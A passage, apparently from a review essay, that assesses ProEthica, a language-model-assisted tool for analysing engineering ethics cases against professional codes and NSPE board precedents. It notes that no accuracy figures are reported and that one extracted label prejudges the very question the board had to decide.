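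Of these systems, ProEthica comes closest to combining expert judgment with breadth. A committee member can trace a conclusion to an extracted obligation, then to a provision of the code or an earlier board decision. The language model does the time-consuming reading, while the experts' judgments remain separate and visible. Unlike GenEth, whose clauses specify in advance how conflicts should be resolved, ProEthica doesn't learn a general rule from the cases. Rauch and Weber demonstrate the process but don't report how often its analyses are correct. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) reports that early tests found relevant precedents, but it gives no figures and presents the system as an aid to human judgment.

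The extraction can also contain an ethical judgment that looks like a fact. ProEthica listed "Uses AI without verification" as one of the actions, but according to the questions NSPE put to the board, the engineer thoroughly checked the report and reviewed the design documents "at a high level". The board had to decide, among other things, whether such a review was good enough, and the label already contains an answer before the comparison with precedents begins. A user can correct the label, but only if she notices it among the other items.
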